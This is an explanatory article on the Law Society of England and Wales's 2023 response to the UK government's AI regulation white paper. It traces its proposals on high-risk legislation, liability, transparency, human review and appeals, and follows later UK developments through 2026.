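# The Law Society of England and Wales's response to the UK's 2023 AI regulation white paper

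## What the white paper proposed and how the Law Society answered

The UK government's March 2023 white paper on artificial intelligence proposed that existing regulators oversee AI under five shared principles, with no AI statute at first. The Law Society of England and Wales, the professional body for solicitors, responded in June. It accepted the regulator-led approach and also asked for legislation on the riskiest uses, clear rules on who is liable when AI causes harm, and alignment between UK rules and those of other countries.

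### The government's proposal

Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament on 29 March 2023. The problem she described was raised largely by industry. The UK had no general AI law, so a company using AI had to work out for itself how data protection, equality, consumer and sector-specific law applied. The government gave the example of a fictional insurer that delays launching an algorithm to set premiums because it cannot tell what compliance requires. Ministers also accepted that some risks fell into gaps between regulators, and that in other areas regulators might make conflicting demands.

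The white paper left existing regulators in charge. Bodies such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, would use their existing powers to apply the five principles in their own fields. The government rejected a single AI regulator because it expected one to add confusion and conflict with the work of specialist regulators. It also declined to label whole sectors or technologies as high risk. In its view, a chatbot that sorts customer queries for a clothes shop needs lighter treatment than a similar one used in medical diagnosis.

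The government described AI by two traits, adaptivity and autonomy, rather than fixing a legal definition. Adaptivity means that a trained system can draw inferences its programmers never envisaged. Autonomy is the ability of some systems to make decisions without a human's express intent or continuing control.

The five principles build on an earlier set from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation:

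- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should function securely, safely and reliably throughout their life, and those responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the people concerned should be able to find out how, when and for what purpose a system is in use, and to understand how it reaches decisions, to a degree that fits the risk.
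- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly against individuals or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: organisations should oversee the supply and use of AI effectively, with clear lines of accountability from design to decommissioning.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to contest an AI decision or outcome that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

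Under the last of these, regulators would explain existing routes to redress, but the government would create no new rights or routes for the time being.

Regulators could easily interpret the five principles differently, so the white paper proposed a set of central functions. The government would monitor whether the framework was working, keep a register of AI risks across the economy, and look for conflicts in how regulators interpreted the principles. It would also scan for new developments, inform businesses and the public, and check that UK rules could work alongside foreign ones. It would set up a sandbox, a scheme in which regulators help companies bring new products to market. The government would perform these functions itself at first, though ministers left open the possibility of an independent body later.

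The principles would have no legal force at first. Some regulators had told the government that they lacked a statutory basis for considering them. The government expected to introduce a statutory duty to have due regard to the principles "when parliamentary time allows", unless monitoring showed that regulators were applying them effectively without one. The duty would require a regulator to demonstrate that it had taken the principles into account, but the regulator could still conclude that one of them called for no action in its field.

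Donelan wrote in her foreword that rushing to legislate would risk placing undue burdens on businesses. The government argued that rigid requirements could hold back innovation and slow its own response as the technology changed. It cited a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, then its chief scientific adviser, who had warned against regulating too early, and it wanted stronger evidence before deciding what to enact. If a gap appeared, Parliament could pass a targeted measure. That is a reasonable answer for a business worried about clumsy rules, but it offers less to someone harmed by an AI system in the meantime, who would have only the remedies the law already provided.

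### The Law Society and the Solicitors Regulation Authority

The Law Society represents solicitors, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates them. Accounts of the response sometimes confuse the two. The law firm Collyer Bristow (2023), for example, calls the Society "the regulator".

The mistake has a basis in statute, because Parliament listed the Law Society as an "approved regulator" in the *Legal Services Act 2007, Schedule 4*, for activities such as conducting litigation and appearing in court on a client's behalf. But approved regulators must keep their representative work separate from their regulatory work. The Legal Services Board, which oversees all the legal regulators, therefore lists the Society in *Approved regulators* as the representative body for solicitors and the SRA as the independent regulatory body.

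In 2020, the leaders of the Law Society and the SRA announced in *A joint statement from Simon Davis, Law Society president and Anna Bradley* that the SRA would become a distinct legal entity within the Law Society Group. According to Legal Futures' *Law Society hives off SRA*, the SRA still needed the Society's approval for major changes to its role, such as whom it regulates.

Under the white paper's design, the SRA, rather than the Law Society, would apply the five principles to solicitors. The Law Society was speaking for the solicitors who would be subject to the principles. The SRA regulates solicitors, their firms and everyone who works in those firms. The Legal Services Board oversees the SRA, and two UK secretaries of state later wrote to the Board about the framework.

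### Why solicitors had a stake

Tom Whittaker, a lawyer at Burges Salmon, reports in *The Law Society response to UK Government White Paper on AI Regulation* that the Society describes its overarching purpose as safeguarding the rule of law in the interests of the public and the client. Its objectives include promoting access to justice and supporting its members' businesses. The response reflects both aims, and some of its requests support members' businesses at least as much as they promote access to justice.

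The Society was hopeful about access to justice. It thought AI might widen access to legal services, and it did not want regulation to prevent that. It was more worried about confidentiality. Legal professional privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure, and a solicitor who enters a client's papers into an AI tool needs to know that the protection still applies. The Society wanted privilege safeguarded in future regulation and in the use of AI systems.

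Each country was writing its own AI rules, which made things harder for firms that work across borders. In its response, the Law Society warned that divergence from EU and US regimes "adds complexity for law firms" when they work out which ethical guidelines apply and where, according to the Law Society Gazette.

Solicitors also advise clients on AI. The government's hypothetical insurer, which cannot tell which rules govern its pricing algorithm, is the sort of client that would go to a law firm. Advising on a principle such as transparency is hard while it has no legal definition. Collyer Bristow reports that the Society wanted such terms defined in law so that businesses and legal professionals could understand their responsibilities.

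By January 2026, two-thirds of lawyers were using AI tools in their work, but they remained uncertain about the exact requirements on data security, oversight and liability, according to the Law Society's *The legal sector needs clarity more than flexibility to make the most* (2026).

### The response in outline

The consultation closed on 21 June 2023. It drew 409 responses, according to the UK government's *AI regulation* (2023), from large companies, universities, charities, regulators, professional bodies and members of the public. The Law Society published its response on 27 June, and Gazette.ie's *Britain urged not to diverge from EU on AI rules* (2023) appeared the same day. The 48-page response concentrates on justice and legal services, though Whittaker suggests that its points may apply by analogy elsewhere. Macfarlanes says in *Approaching AI in the legal sector* that it worked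 with the Society on the text.

Most of what circulates about the response comes from shorter documents. The Law Society issued two of them, a web summary titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* and a press release titled *Legal sector must play an integral role in the advancement and regulation*. Both mostly list recommendations and give little reasoning. The Gazette and the law firms provide some of the arguments by quoting or paraphrasing the full text, but each chose what interested its own readers.

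A list like this shows what the Society asked for, but not how it answered each consultation question, which objections it considered, or how it would have drafted the legislation it wanted. Secondhand accounts can also be inaccurate. Collyer Bristow, for example, treats the proposed AI officer as a post within a government department, whereas the Society, in its press release, places the officer inside the organisations that develop or use AI.

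The accounts agree that the Society called for a blend of adaptable, principle-based regulation and firm legislation. It supported letting each regulator take an approach suited to its expertise, which it called pragmatic. But it wanted legislation for "high-risk contexts" and "dangerous capabilities", and it wanted both terms defined, along with "meaningful human intervention" in AI-assisted decisions. Lubna Shuja, the Society's president at the time, also asked how the government would deal with discrepancies between sectors and regulators.

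The Society's position therefore differed from the government's, though less sharply than some others did. *The UK's White Paper*, a comparison of several responses by the law firm B P Collins, describes the Competition and Markets Authority as supporting a start without legislation. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, by contrast, thought regulators would need a statutory duty if they were to take the principles seriously. The Law Society was more guarded about that duty. According to Collyer Bristow, it said that any legislation should above all be clear, but should not be overly restrictive, because AI was advancing too quickly for inflexible rules.

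Whittaker sets out the recommendations in six groups:

1. A blended approach to regulation, including legislation on high-risk uses, appeal mechanisms guided by regulators, and an AI officer in certain organisations.
2. Recognition of the legal profession's expertise, through places in expert groups and better legal and ethical education.
3. Economic growth, through clarity on procurement and intellectual property, a better insurance market for AI, and support for small and medium-sized enterprises.
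4. Public trust, through mandatory transparency when government or public services use AI, stronger due diligence, and attention to accessibility and to the competence of the people overseeing AI.
5. Less divergence, duplication and fragmentation, both between sectors at home and between the UK and other countries.
6. Building the capability of regulators and of the UK workforce.

The Society also called for explicit regulations on liability, which it described as urgent. The profession's interests are most obvious in the second group of recommendations. Lawyers have knowledge that a regulator would need, but a professional body can be expected to recommend its own members, and there is little evidence in the published summaries that lawyers had been left out of the process.

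The Society issued much the same recommendations again on 31 October 2023, ahead of the government's AI Safety Summit, as Victoria McCarron reported in *AI Safety Summit*. The government formally replied to the consultation in February 2024 and put off general legislation.

### Procurement, intellectual property and small firms

The third group contains requests that have less to do with preventing harm than with helping businesses buy, build and use AI.

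The Law Society wanted more clarity on procurement, but its documents differ on who should provide it. The press release refers to requiring companies to be clear about their procurement practices. The web summary lists "providing clarity on procurement practices" as a way to drive growth, without saying who would provide it. The first version would put a new obligation on businesses, while government guidance could satisfy the second. Macfarlanes adds that procurement should be sensitive to risk, with buyers weighing an AI system's benefits, risks and limitations. The government's offer to buyers was voluntary. It expected technical standards and assurance techniques (methods for checking that a system is trustworthy) to give buyers the confidence they needed.

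The UK government left the balance between the rights of content producers and the interests of AI developers outside the scope of the white paper's framework. It said it would take forward Vallance's recommendation on generative AI and intellectual property separately. The Law Society asked the government to communicate a clear position on intellectual property, but did not say what that position should be in the summaries published in June 2023.

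The Law Society gave more specific views in February 2025, when it answered a government consultation on copyright and AI. Law firms have interests on both sides of this issue because many use AI to deliver their services and they may also own copyright in their own work. According to its *AI and lawtech policy*, the Society called for proportionate legal consequences for developers who ignore a rights reservation, which is a copyright owner's notice that others may not use a work without permission. It also sought standard formats for these reservations, more transparency from AI developers and a new compensation fund for copyright owners. However, it wanted the law to allow training on certain publicly available datasets, such as the annual reporting disclosures of public companies. The earlier summaries don't show that the Society already held these positions when it answered the white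 paper.

The Society requested "targeted support" for small and medium-sized enterprises. The government had made much of the case for this in the white paper, where it observed that small businesses and start-ups often cannot afford both to comply with complex rules and to develop new products, and that most digital technology businesses employ fewer than 50 people. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants made a similar point in its response. According to Collyer Bristow's summary, the association said that a large firm may have in-house regulatory advisers, while a small one may be unable to commit to AI until it knows the rules.

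As with copyright, the Law Society gave more detail later. In its November 2024 response to the government's proposed industrial strategy, it asked for grants and other schemes to help small and medium-sized law firms with lawtech, the technology used to deliver or support legal services. It also wanted AI training funded through the new growth and skills levy, and help with cybersecurity for smaller firms. Two months later it commented on AI Management Essentials, a government tool that gives organisations, including smaller ones, practical steps for managing AI systems. The Society expected the tool to improve AI literacy in the legal sector, but asked for a better structure and a risk section that took account of client requirements and financial impacts.

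## Deciding what to legislate and how to coordinate regulators

The Law Society wanted legislation to focus on high-risk contexts and dangerous capabilities. Whether a context is high risk depends on where and how people use a system. A dangerous capability is an ability of the system itself that could lead to significant harm, whatever its makers intended. In its February 2024 reply to the consultation, the UK government gave the example of a drug discovery model that someone could misuse to create harmful compounds.

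The published accounts of the Society's response contain tests for high-risk contexts, but none for dangerous capabilities.

### What would count as high risk

Whittaker reports four examples of what the Society thought would make a use of AI high risk:

- The system's output takes effect at once, before anyone has checked it.
- The work that the AI does counts as a regulated activity.
- The system has a significant influence on human rights.
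- The system has caused substantial harm, or could do so.

The Society also wanted lawmakers to consider how vulnerable the affected people are. Two invented cases illustrate how these markers might apply.

Suppose a government department runs a system that looks for signs of benefit fraud and stops a payment as soon as it finds them, without an official reviewing the case first. A claimant who then cannot pay the rent suffers substantial harm. The decision may also affect human rights, since courts have treated some welfare benefits as possessions that human rights law protects. Many claimants are ill, disabled or short of money. This use would be high risk on almost any reading. The only doubtful marker is "regulated activity", because a department does not need a regulator's permission to pay benefits.

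A solicitor advising a company on buying another business might use an AI tool to search the target's contracts for clauses that let a customer leave if the owner changes. The solicitor checks each result before advising, so nothing happens without human review, and the search hardly affects human rights. Harm is harder to rule out, because the solicitor will notice if the tool picks out the wrong clause but may never learn of one it missed, and a missed clause could cost the client a great deal of money.

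It is also unclear whether the contract search is a regulated activity. The term could cover everything a solicitor does at work, because the SRA regulates solicitors. Or it might cover only work that the law reserves to authorised people, such as conducting litigation. Reviewing a commercial contract is not usually reserved. On the broad reading, and if one marker is enough, nearly every AI tool in a law firm would be high risk. The Society is unlikely to have wanted that, given its warning against overly restrictive legislation.

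The published accounts don't specify how many markers a use must meet, or whether the developer, the user or a regulator would decide if it meets them. They are also vague about the consequences of meeting them. The Law Society said in its press release that legislation would establish where AI is unacceptable and where it is "inappropriate for AI to make zero-sum decisions", but it did not define that phrase.

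In game theory, a situation is zero-sum when one side gains exactly what the other loses. Two families competing for one council flat are roughly in that position. Refusing bail is not zero-sum, because nobody else gains the liberty that the defendant loses, yet bail is among the decisions many lawyers would be most reluctant to leave to a machine. The Society may have meant all-or-nothing decisions, which would include bail but also the decisions of a spam filter. Parliament would need a different phrase or a careful definition of "zero-sum".

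The government had rejected fixed categories because the same technology can be harmless in one setting and risky in another. Most of the Society's markers answer this objection fairly well because they concern the effects of a particular use. The exception is "regulated activity", which could cover harmless uses simply because they take place in a regulated field. Legislation based on immediate effects, rights and harm would be easier to defend, though the businesses applying it would still need an explanation of "significant" and "substantial".

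### Keeping regulators consistent

Collyer Bristow's *Regulators respond to Government's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation white paper* (2023) gives an example of why the Society worried about discrepancies between regulators. Under data protection law, people have a right to request human intervention to challenge certain AI decisions. In the white paper, the government asked regulators only to "consider the suitability" of requiring an operator to justify a decision. One regulator might require a justification while another did not, and the Society warned that such wide discretion could cause uncertainty across sectors.

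One of the Law Society's remedies was to align the five principles with existing data protection norms, in the UK and elsewhere. That would give regulators a common starting point that many businesses already know, but it would not help much with harms that don't involve personal data, such as those from a faulty control system in a factory. Macfarlanes adds that regulators may need more support, guidance and resources to apply the principles.

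The Society does not directly state in its published summaries whether it supported the statutory duty to have due regard to the principles, or which central functions it wanted. The closest statement is its general call, reported by Collyer Bristow, for clear and flexible legislation. Its concern about discrepancies implies a need for some coordination. The duty alone would not provide this, since two regulators could both have due regard to fairness and still disagree about what it requires. The central functions were more relevant, because the government would use them to look for such conflicts.

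The problem remained in December 2025, when Janis Wong, a policy adviser at the Society, appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights. She said that sector-specific regulation can draw on a sector's expertise but may also lead to fragmentation that inadvertently harms justice and human rights (transcript of *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025).

### Matching other countries' rules

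The Society wanted the UK's definition of AI to match an established one. Whittaker and Macfarlanes both mention two definitions as international benchmarks, the OECD's and the one in the National Security and Investment Act, but the Act is a UK law that lets ministers block business deals on security grounds. Adopting the OECD's definition would help firms that work in several countries, while adopting the Act's would mainly make UK law more consistent.

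A shared definition also has to be workable. Wong told the committee that overly technical definitions may make regulation less effective, while broad ones could cover traditional machine learning and low-risk tools. If legislation applied only to high-risk contexts, a broad definition would matter less, because the risk test would exclude most ordinary software.

According to the Law Gazette, the Society also urged the government not to diverge from the EU and to keep the UK attractive for investment and innovation. Those aims can conflict. The EU was then drafting its AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and puts detailed obligations on others, while the UK government was promoting its lighter approach partly as a reason to invest in Britain.

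The secondhand accounts also do not make clear what kind of alignment the Society had in mind. The Law Gazette refers to EU and US "principles-based regimes", whereas Collyer Bristow says the Society pointed to the "hard law-based approaches" of both. The EU was preparing a binding statute and the US had no general federal law on AI, so neither label fits both places well, and the UK could not have followed both models closely.

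By the time Wong gave evidence, the EU Act was in force, with obligations due to start in stages. She explained that its bans include social scoring and certain uses of biometric identification and emotion recognition. The Act can also apply to UK organisations that license or deploy AI in the EU, or whose systems produce outputs there. Large international law firms would therefore have to comply with it and advise clients on it, whatever Parliament decided. In Wong's view, if the UK permitted uses that the EU bans, it would depart from the EU on values as well as regulation.

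However, in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems as part of its digital omnibus. Wong mentioned concerns about missing technical standards, unclear guidance and the breadth of the Act's requirements on AI literacy. A UK government that had copied the high-risk rules early would have faced the same difficulties, and might have had to amend its own law to keep up. This is a fair argument for waiting, though it applies less to the Act's bans.

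The UK had also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, but had not ratified it by December 2025. Louise Hooper, a barrister who appeared alongside Wong, told the committee that the state is responsible for enforcing human rights, including when private companies breach them. She thought the UK probably needed some changes to legislation to cover the risks.

### The government's reply in February 2024

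The government kept its approach largely intact. It said that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured", but that binding measures introduced too soon could miss the real risks, go out of date or stifle innovation. It would legislate only if existing protections were inadequate and ministers doubted that all the relevant parties would carry out voluntary measures effectively. Ministers would also have to conclude that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk, and that a targeted measure would reduce it significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

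Under these conditions, people who want new law must make the case for it. In the invented benefits case, ministers could reply that claimants already have rights of appeal and the protection of data protection law. The Society could answer that an appeal comes after the payment has stopped, so a rule requiring review before then would prevent harm that an appeal can only repair. The government did not discuss that kind of trade-off in its reply.

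The government did move closer to the Society's position on dangerous capabilities. Ministers accepted that regulators working within their own fields might miss the risks of highly capable general-purpose models, which many organisations build into their own products. A biased model, for example, could cause discrimination in both healthcare and recruitment, and no single regulator would be responsible for the model itself. The government therefore set out a case for future binding requirements on the few companies that develop these models. The requirements might cover transparency about training data, risk management and corporate governance.

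The government suggested deciding which models to include by combining the computing power used in training with tests of what a model can do in risky areas. Half of the respondents to a question about computing power thought it an inadequate measure, and many expected any threshold to go out of date quickly. The government agreed that the measure was imperfect, but argued that some controls might have to apply before anyone knew what a model could do.

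The consultation results gave ministers some support for waiting, but also showed demand for a firmer legal basis. The shares below come from the UK government's summary and are based on the people who answered each question.

| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A statutory duty would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates | Over half |
| Regulators would need more resources to carry out that duty | Nearly a quarter |
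| Further targeted statutory measures were necessary | About a third |
| Wider measures were needed, such as an AI law, a new regulator or strict rules in certain contexts | "Some", which the government defined as a tenth to a fifth |
| Central functions would benefit the framework | Nearly all |
| Coordination and consistency between regulators were a concern | Nearly half |
| The approach struck the right balance between innovation and risk | Half agreed, over a third disagreed |

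The Society's concern about discrepancies was therefore common, while its call for legislation on high-risk contexts was closest to a minority view. These percentages are only a rough guide to opinion. The government warned that respondents might not represent the public, and it excluded 84 emailed submissions from the percentages because they did not follow the consultation questions.

The government does not name the Law Society in its summary of the evidence or in its list of respondents. The list covers only people and organisations that used the online survey, and 150 of the 359 submissions that the government analysed came by email, so officials may still have considered the Law Society's response. The government counted 13 submissions from legal services or professional advisory bodies but did not report their views separately.

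Ministers said they still expected to introduce the statutory duty after a trial period, but would first evaluate whether it was necessary. They had asked several regulators, including the Legal Services Board, to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024, and intended to use those plans to help them decide.

The government moved faster on coordination than on legislation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had already recruited a team to monitor AI risks across the economy. The government also published guidance for regulators and promised a steering committee of officials and key regulators by spring 2024. The white paper had suggested a central pool of experts, but regulators wanted skills suited to their own fields, so the government offered them £10 million to build their own expertise instead. These steps partly met the Society's request, but the committee was for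 sharing knowledge and could not order regulators to settle a disagreement.

### AI bills from 2024 to 2026

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. These would have dealt with part of what the Society called dangerous capabilities. They would not have covered an ordinary system that stops benefit payments, because the risk there comes from how a department uses it.

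The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. The government had plans for a Regulating for Growth Bill, but this was not the law on powerful models that it had promised in 2024.

The government's priorities had also shifted. In January 2025 it published an AI action plan centred on economic growth. Ellen Lefley, a senior lawyer at the legal reform charity JUSTICE, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the plan did not contain the phrase "human rights". She also objected that the plan qualified its one sentence on protecting vulnerable people by saying that protection must not hinder growth. The Society had included both human rights and vulnerability in its account of high risk.

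Two members of the House of Lords, Lord Holmes and Lord Clement-Jones, each introduced a private member's bill, which is a bill from a parliamentarian who is not a minister. Hooper called the two bills a really good starting point for a law covering both public bodies and private companies. She said they would bring in transparency, accountability, explainability and assessments of the effects on fundamental rights. Such a law would be closer to what the Society wanted in 2023 than one aimed only at the largest developers. But private members' bills seldom pass without government support, and the committee's chair asked whether the government should be doing the job itself.

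### Whether the Society changed its position

The Society's language had softened by the end of 2025. When the committee's chair asked whether AI needed new legislation, Wong replied that any regulation should rest on principles such as fairness, accountability and explainability, supported by assessments that make them measurable. She later said the Society favoured a "risk and principles-based approach" to any further domestic regulation. She also warned that too much regulation could make the UK "a taker as opposed to a maker" of technology.

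A preference for regulation based on risk and principles is compatible with what the Society said in 2023, but the firm request for a statute was missing. Wong was answering aloud, and witnesses had not yet corrected the transcript, so her wording may not reflect a considered change of policy. Still, she did not repeat the request when the chair gave her a clear opportunity to do so.

The Society went further in January 2026 in its response to the government's plans for an AI Growth Lab. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Lawyers need more guidance on use of AI, Law Society tells Government*, the lab would be a sandbox for AI products that current regulation hinders, and could remove "unnecessary legal barriers" in fields including legal services. The Society opposed loosening the rules for lawyers. The Law Society's *AI and lawtech* says that existing professional regulation is not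 a barrier to AI development, and that solicitors need practical guidance on how to apply it. The Society wanted strong oversight of any sandbox for legal services and for reserved legal work to stay with regulated professionals.

The Society also opposed any weakening of privilege or client confidentiality for the sake of AI innovation and economic growth. Legal Futures' *Clients demanding AI chatbots to "circumvent lawyers"* reports that law firms had told the Society that clients had very little desire to see confidentiality duties modified or disapplied. Large firms were more interested in having the duty clarified. The Society wanted guidance instead of new or amended regulation. Today's Conveyancer lists some of the points the Society wanted clarified, such as whether lawyers must always oversee AI and how they should anonymise client data before entering it into an AI platform.

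That last request is compatible with the Society's 2023 call for firm legislation, because the two consultations asked about different things. The 2023 consultation covered AI across the whole economy, including fields where people had few protections. The Growth Lab consultation raised the possibility of relaxing rules, and the Society was talking about solicitors, whom the SRA already regulates. Someone can want a new law for automated benefit decisions without wanting one for law firms. The Society's position also suits its members, who would keep their reserved work and avoid further rules, although clients benefit from confidentiality and professional standards too.

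The two positions are harder to reconcile on regulated activities. In 2023 the Society cited these as an example of a high-risk context that needed legislation, and conducting litigation is a regulated activity however the term is interpreted. By 2026 it thought existing professional rules, with better guidance, were enough for lawyers who use AI in such work.

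## Making the five principles work in practice

The white paper's five principles describe good outcomes but leave regulators to decide what organisations must do to achieve them. The Law Society proposed more specific duties for several of the principles. A hypothetical case helps show where each duty would matter.

A blind man applies online to his council's hardship fund. His screen reader, software that reads web pages aloud, skips a badly labelled box asking for his rent, so he leaves it empty. The council's AI system treats the empty box as a rent of zero and gives him a low score for need. An officer with dozens of cases to clear that afternoon accepts the score, and the council writes to tell the man he does not qualify.

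### An accessible form

The Society wanted the principle of fairness to include accessibility. According to Whittaker, it thought that fairness as defined in data protection law does not require organisations to design products and services for disabled users from the start. The Society suggested adopting the accessibility requirement of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. Whittaker doesn't identify this requirement, but it may be the Consumer Duty, which was about to come into force and requires firms to consider the needs of vulnerable customers.

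Under such a requirement, the council would have to test its form with people who use screen readers before launching it and again after each major change. The Equality Act 2010 already requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, so the Society's version would add most if it also applied to the company that built the form.

The council might not notice the failure from one refusal. The Society's Janis Wong told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that automated decisions may look broadly free from bias individually while producing patterns across a group that nobody spots. The council would need to compare how often disabled applicants and other applicants abandon the form or are refused. The Society also proposed a due diligence system that would oblige organisations to identify, track and manage AI risks, so the council would have to record a complaint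 about the rent box and act on it.

### Notice that AI was involved

The Society wanted the government to mandate transparency across public services, so that people know when and how AI systems make or inform decisions about them. Suppose a council officer refuses a man's application after considering a score from an AI system. The Society's rule would apply because the score informed the officer's decision, so the council would have to mention it in the refusal letter. Without the rule, the man would probably assume that an officer had read his form and judged his needs, and he would have no reason to ask about software.

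Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE told the committee that people cannot seek redress for harm from AI if they do not know it was used. She said they have a right to information about automated decisions, but no equivalent right when a human is also involved. She gave the example of facial recognition, where the Home Office had just released evidence that algorithms police had used for over a year were, by her account, 100 times more inaccurate for black women than for white women. Police did not have to disclose their use of the tool in a particular case, so someone under arrest could not find out whether it had contributed to the intelligence against them.

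A duty to disclose every decision that AI informs could also cover trivial uses, such as an officer asking a chatbot to tidy the wording of a letter, and people might then ignore the notices. BILETA, an association of academic technology lawyers, raised a similar problem in *AI White Paper, consultation response*, by Blakely, Diker Vanberg and colleagues. The response proposed pop-up reminders that content is AI-generated, but warned against copying cookie notices, which are often long and rarely read.

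The government's main tool for disclosure is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format in which public bodies publish details of the algorithmic tools they use. The barrister Louise Hooper told the committee that the standard was mandatory but that public bodies were not using it properly and had left some algorithms out. She wanted it to be required by statute. Lefley wanted to extend the requirement from central government to all public bodies, which would include the council.

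Lefley also wanted public bodies to tell people when they had used AI in a decision about them, because even a complete public register would not show the man that software had scored his own form. Wong went further and told the committee that "just informing is insufficient", because data protection law alone does not prevent unethical uses of AI.

### An explanation that locates the error

Suppose the council does tell the man that his score was low because his rent was low. That accurately describes the calculation, and if he sees the zero he may spot the mistake. But the next person who leaves the box empty will get the same result unless someone finds out why the software entered a zero.

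This is why the Society asked for interpretability as well as transparency and explainability. It wanted people to understand why a system's prediction was wrong and to locate the error in the decision-making mechanism or its underlying connections. Macfarlanes adds that they should then be able to correct the error. The council would need the supplier's cooperation and a record of what the applicant entered, what the system received and which version produced the score. If it corrected the man's result but the same fault kept affecting other applicants, it would not meet the standard.

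This fault should be easy to find because it lies in ordinary software. Faults in the model itself can be much harder to locate. An auditor can check a scorecard with a dozen fixed weights line by line, but a large neural network's output depends on millions or billions of numbers, and researchers often cannot trace a mistake to a specific part of it. They can change one answer on the form, such as the person's postcode, and see whether the score moves. This may show that the model relies on the postcode, but not how it came to do so.

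A strict interpretability rule would therefore exclude many current models from the decisions it covered. That may be acceptable for hardship grants, where a council could use a simpler system. The rule is harder to justify for medical scans if a complex model finds tumours that simpler ones miss. The published accounts don't make clear whether the Society wanted the same standard everywhere or a stricter one for riskier uses.

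### Review by a human

The Society told the government that existing routes to contest AI decisions and obtain redress were inadequate. According to the Law Gazette, its main reason was that the law did not clearly define terms such as "meaningful human intervention". The Society also wanted a clear division between the tasks and decisions that humans should handle and those they could delegate to technology. It wanted human review to be mandatory where an AI decision could cause substantial harm.

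Judging by Whittaker's summary, the Society thought a competent overseer would need the skills, resources and knowledge of the field to scrutinise the system, and the authority to question or override it. In the hardship case, the reviewer would need to see the original form and have time to call the applicant, because they could not tell from the score alone that it was wrong.

Parliament has since changed the law on such decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's general data protection regulation. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human has meaningful involvement in taking it, and as significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Under *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Act, an organisation that makes a significant decision by solely automated means must provide four safeguards:

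- information about the decision
- a way for the person to make representations
- human intervention, if the person wants it
- a way to contest the decision.

The man's rights therefore depend on whether the officer's acceptance of the score counts as meaningful involvement. If it does, the four safeguards do not apply, and he has fewer rights under these rules than if no human had been involved. If it does not, the council owes him all four safeguards, but it may believe otherwise and never offer them.

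He may still have other protection. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review that the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, found that many automated decisions outside Article 22 still carry duties of review and transparency under wider data protection law or public sector frameworks. But an applicant who does not know about the score is unlikely to invoke those duties.

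The Act does not fully resolve the Society's complaint about definitions. It makes meaningful involvement the legal test, but leaves the Secretary of State to specify by regulation which cases do or do not meet it. The third safeguard is "human intervention", without the word "meaningful", although a review that could not change the outcome would offer little protection.

In other respects the Act loosened the rules. Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at TLT, explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that it replaced a general ban, which had narrow exceptions, with a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Wong said that organisations would no longer need a person's consent for automated decisions, and Hooper reported that some campaign groups thought the Act had weakened protections. The Information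 Commissioner's Office (ICO) has described the new approach as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

To help explain the test, the ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March, with new material on how organisations can tell whether a decision falls within the rules. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* describes the essential requirement as active and genuine involvement by someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has authority to change it. The officer in the hardship case had that authority, but it is much less certain that glancing at a score for a few seconds counts as active and genuine involvement. A statutory code of practice was also in preparation by June, according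 to GDPR Local's *ICO Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A better definition would not stop officers from deferring to the system. It is usually right, they have a queue of cases, and overriding a score may take more explaining than accepting it. The ICO found signs of this when it looked at recruitment tools used by more than 30 employers. The law firm A&O Shearman reports in *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* that employers often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations were applying meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

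In its web summary, the Society recommended "evidence-based performance metrics" but gave no further detail. One useful measure of human review would be how often reviewers change the result. A low rate, however, could mean either that the system is accurate or that reviewers are missing its errors. The council could learn more by adding cases with known errors, such as a rent of zero, and counting how many its officers catch.

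### Somewhere to appeal

If the reviewer confirms the council's refusal, the man needs another way to challenge it. The Society proposed appeal mechanisms guided by regulators, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether regulators would hear appeals themselves or only set rules for organisations to follow. An internal appeal would be cheaper, but the council would be judging its own decision. A regulator would be more independent but would need staff and legal powers.

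It is also unclear which regulator would be responsible. The ICO could examine how the council used the man's data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission could consider disability discrimination, but neither is responsible for deciding who should receive a hardship grant. Without a clear route of appeal, the man might have to seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Few people would risk the expense for a small grant. Lefley told the committee that the cost and slowness of judicial review help explain why only one case had challenged police use of facial recognition.

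BILETA put more weight on these practical barriers than the Society did. Blakely and colleagues called existing routes unclear, slow and expensive, and expected people to struggle to find the right regulator among many. They asked for appeals, judicial review, a clear way to reach a regulator, and class actions, in which people with similar complaints sue together. A class action could help if the empty box had caused hundreds of refusals, each too small to justify a separate case. The association wanted legislation similar to the EU's proposed AI Act, but for enforcement it suggested a body to coordinate existing regulators in one answer and favoured a single regulator in another.

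In its *White paper* (2023), the charity JUSTICE called transparency a "gateway" principle, because people cannot assess or challenge a system they cannot see. It wanted those who develop and use AI to have a statutory duty to act responsibly, whereas the duty the government was considering would have bound only regulators. It also thought a central body was critical for finding gaps in the regulatory system.

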